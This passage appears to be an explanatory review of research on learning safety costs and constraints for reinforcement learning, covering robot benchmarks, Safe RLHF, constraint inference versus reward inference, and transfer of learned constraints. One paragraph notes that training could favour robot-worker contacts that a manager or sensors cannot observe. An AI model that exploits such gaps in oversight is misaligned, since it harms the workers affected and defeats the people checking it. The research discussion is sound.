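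The next table compares average true costs after training. The agent in the third column learned from the true cost itself. The last column gives the full method's reward as a percentage of that agent's reward.

| Task | Budget | Cost, agent given the true cost | Cost, standard comparison model | Cost, full method | Reward, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 4.66 | 90% |
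| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 4.62 | 87% |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.85 | 89% |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 | Over 99% |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 | 67% |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 | 97% |

The full method stayed within the hidden budget on all six tasks, while the standard model exceeded it on five. Yet the two classified episodes as safe or unsafe with similar accuracy, such as 82% for the standard model and 80% for the full method on Button. A developer who checked only this accuracy would not have noticed that the standard model's robots were 27% over budget.

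Li and colleagues also ran Chirra and colleagues' method. On Goal, it earned a quarter as much reward as the agent given the true cost. Its learned cost averaged 90 when the true cost was 8. Li and colleagues attribute this overestimate to labels that cover long segments.

The full method has its own weights to choose, including one on a training term that encourages the cost model to give different episodes clearly different scores. When the researchers raised that weight from 0.001 to 0.01, the reward on Goal fell from 23.4 to 6.5 and the cost rose to 21.9, above the budget of 20. They could see that 0.001 worked better because they could measure the true cost. A company that learned its cost function from people because it couldn't write one down would have no such check, unless it counted injuries or contacts separately.

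### Scripts in place of people

In these three studies, a script rather than a person judged the robots, producing the labels and comparisons from the benchmark's hand-written cost. Li and colleagues also took most of their recordings from an agent trained with that cost. Simulated feedback makes experiments easier to run and repeat. Li and colleagues used up to 20,000 queries for each method, which would be a lot of work for human judges.

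The results show that software can recover a known cost from fairly coarse evidence. They can't show that people would supply a better cost than a designer would write, because the script bases its labels on the cost the designer wrote. If that cost ignores vases, the script will mark an episode full of broken vases as safe. Chirra and colleagues recommend experiments with real people, whose feedback is often noisy, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes consistent, noise-free feedback.

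Real labels could help with harms that sensors miss. In Reach-around, the arm touches the worker four times per shift, but its sensors record only one contact. The worker would probably mark those shifts as unsafe, and the software could learn to avoid the arm positions involved. But a manager watching from behind the arm might see nothing wrong and mark the same shifts as safe. Training would then favour contacts that the manager can't see, much as it favoured contacts that the sensors couldn't detect.

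### Costs learned for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, usually through one reward model that learns their overall preferences. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024, asks people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The helpfulness judgements train the reward model, while the harmlessness judgements, together with safe-or-unsafe labels, train a cost model used to enforce a safety limit.

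Even when the cost function is learned, somebody still has to tell the judges what counts as harmful. Later work has changed other parts of the method. Peng and colleagues' RePO stops very safe answers from making up for unsafe ones. Li and colleagues applied their own method to Safe RLHF's human judgements, using a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the resulting answers. The new method's win rate for harmlessness was 82.1%, against 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and the two were about equal on helpfulness. Li and colleagues call this experiment, their only test on human judgements, preliminary.

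*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes learning constraints that people could state in words, such as a rule against revealing private data. In its much simpler experiment, an agent reads sentences such as "You are in room (2, 3)" and crosses a grid of 25 rooms while avoiding a danger zone, and later a second one. The agent learns from examples of safe and unsafe routes. In the basic version, the learned constraint is a table of each move's estimated danger rather than a sentence, and the designer fixes the penalty weight at 0.5.

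With a small language model called DistilBERT as the agent, the learned constraint led to no violations, but the agent safely reached the goal in only 20% of episodes. With a hand-written constraint, it succeeded in 90%, with fewer than one violation per ten episodes. The agent may therefore have avoided violations under the learned constraint mostly because it seldom made progress toward the goal. The demonstrations also came from a program that already had the locations of the danger zones.

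### When inferring a constraint is inferring a reward

Long before this work, researchers had methods for inferring a reward from demonstrations, known as inverse reinforcement learning. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from 2024, argue that inferring a constraint is often the same problem. The usual method of constraint inference looks for a cost c and a multiplier λ that solve

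max over c and λ of min over π of [ J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc) ]

Here π_E is the expert's policy, r is the known reward, and J(π, r − λc) is the average total of r − λc under the policy π. The bracket is the expert's lead over the best competing policy. The method picks the cost c and multiplier λ that make this lead as large as possible.

But c and λ appear only as a product. Suppose the operator of the factory arm demonstrates Careful, which scores highest when each contact loses between about 6.7 and 20 points. A cost of 1 per contact with λ = 10 and a cost of 10 with λ = 1 both subtract 10 points per contact, so both explain the demonstration. If the software may consider every positive multiple of each cost, it can leave out λ and directly infer the penalty to subtract from the known reward. Hugessen and colleagues prove that this simpler search gives the same answer. They also show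 that if rewards and costs are both weighted sums of the same features, inferring a constraint is a case of inferring a reward.

The proof doesn't cover costs that can only be 0 or 1, like those in Chirra and colleagues' study, because multiplying a cost of 1 by 10 gives a value that isn't allowed.

Hugessen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of their track. The basic reward-inference method had fewer violations than an established constraint-inference method on most measures, and earned at least as much reward before the first violation. Adjustments to the training raised its reward further. The results varied a lot between runs, and the methods used different underlying algorithms, so the researchers don't conclude that reward inference is always better.

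This supports the critics' view that a cost is as hard to specify as a reward, at least when both are learned from demonstrations of one task. However, a budget is still useful once the cost has been learned. If the points per part doubled, a learned penalty of 10 points per contact would fail, just as a hand-written one did, while a budget of 1 on the learned count of contacts would still select Careful. Hugessen and colleagues say that a learned cost needs a new multiplier on each new task, whichever method produced it.

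### Reusing a learned constraint

Ray and colleagues conjectured that a learned cost would carry over between tasks. One obstacle is that a constraint learned from a single task tends to forbid too much. An expert who crosses a building by one route never enters most of the rooms, and the software can't distinguish the dangerous rooms from those that were just out of the way.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues tested constraint learning with a simulated walking robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls at a cost of 1 per step, and the software had to learn where the walls were from experts who avoided them on ten tasks with different routes. The constraint learned from a single task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and combining the ten didn't work either. One constraint learned from all ten tasks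 together came close to the real maze, and the robot matched the experts on both reward and safety.

This is good evidence for learning a shared constraint from varied work, but it doesn't cover new tasks, because the software had demonstrations of all ten. For new tasks, Kim, Swamy and colleagues offer a proof that the learned constraint will be nearly as safe as the expert on average, if the new tasks come from the same source as the old ones and the software has seen enough of those. Halving the possible error takes four times as many tasks. To identify the true constraint everywhere, the software would need a suitable expert policy for every combination of situation and action. If ten yes-or-no facts describe the situation and there are four possible actions, that is already 4,096 combinations.

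They also say it is unclear what budget a new task should have. They use 0 for every task, effectively assuming that one limit suits them all. A factory might want to allow more contact when a robot passes tools to a worker than when it assembles parts, and a learned cost for contact wouldn't determine how much more to allow.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, take a more cautious approach to constraints shared across tasks. Their method learns only the parts of the constraint that it can guarantee are correct, so it may miss some dangers. It requires knowledge of each task's objective and of how the robot's movements affect its surroundings.

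The method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) requires neither kind of knowledge. If two demonstrated behaviours each meet a budget on average, any random mixture of them does too, so the robot can safely choose any of these mixtures. In small grid worlds and a driving simulation, the learned constraints transferred safely to different tasks and environments, while methods that inferred a reward often performed poorly and learned unsafe policies. This supports the conjecture more directly than the maze does. But Kim, Swamy and colleagues object that a robot restricted to mixtures of earlier behaviour may do very badly on a new task. A robot arm given only demonstrations of assembly work could hardly learn to pack boxes this way.

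Other tests change the robot's body and keep the task. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost with a simple robot called Point, then used it to train Doggo, a four-legged robot, on the same task of reaching places. With the transferred cost, Doggo stayed within the budget and earned 1.20 points, compared with 1.45 with the true cost. The transferred cost depended only on the surroundings, because the researchers had excluded information about Point's own body. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Malik, Anwar and colleagues, also reports constraints that transfer to new agents. A factory could use this when it replaces a robot arm, but these tests don't show that one cost can serve ten jobs.

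### What would count as an advantage

To show that constraints are easier to learn than rewards, researchers would have to give constraint inference and reward inference the same information. Constraint inference is usually given the task reward, while reward inference usually has to learn the whole reward. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a web page about Hugessen and colleagues' method, says that inferring constraints with a known reward is potentially an easier problem, but that the usual way of solving it may be more complex than inferring a reward.

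Two comparison methods in Chirra and colleagues' study give some evidence on whether separating safety from reward helps, but it is mixed. Both methods imitate good episodes and avoid bad ones, but one combines reward and safety into a single judgement and the other keeps them separate. On one circling task, the method that kept them separate broke the constraint in 11% of steps, against 35% for the combined method. On HalfCheetah, it broke the constraint in 59% of steps and the combined method never did, although it earned far more reward than the combined method.

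A fairer test would have real people judge videos of a simulated arm working beside a person. One method would learn a separate cost from their judgements, and another would learn a single reward. Both would be given the points per part, and the simulator would count contacts. If the first method needed far fewer judgements to bring contacts down to an agreed limit at the same output, that would show constraints are easier to learn. If Hugessen and colleagues' result holds in practice, both methods should need about the same number of judgements.

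Researchers would have to test reuse separately, on several new jobs with different points per part. They would try the learned cost with a budget and a new multiplier, the same cost as a penalty with its old weight, and a reward learned afresh from new judgements. The advocates would be right about reuse if the learned cost and budget kept actual contacts within the limit without any new judgements, while the other two methods either failed to do so or needed many new judgements. If the old penalty did just as well, the cost would be reusable but the budget would have added nothing. At least one of the new jobs should involve handing tools to the worker, where some contact is part of the work. If the learned cost prevented the arm from doing that job, people would have to supply new judgements for it, or at least a new budget.
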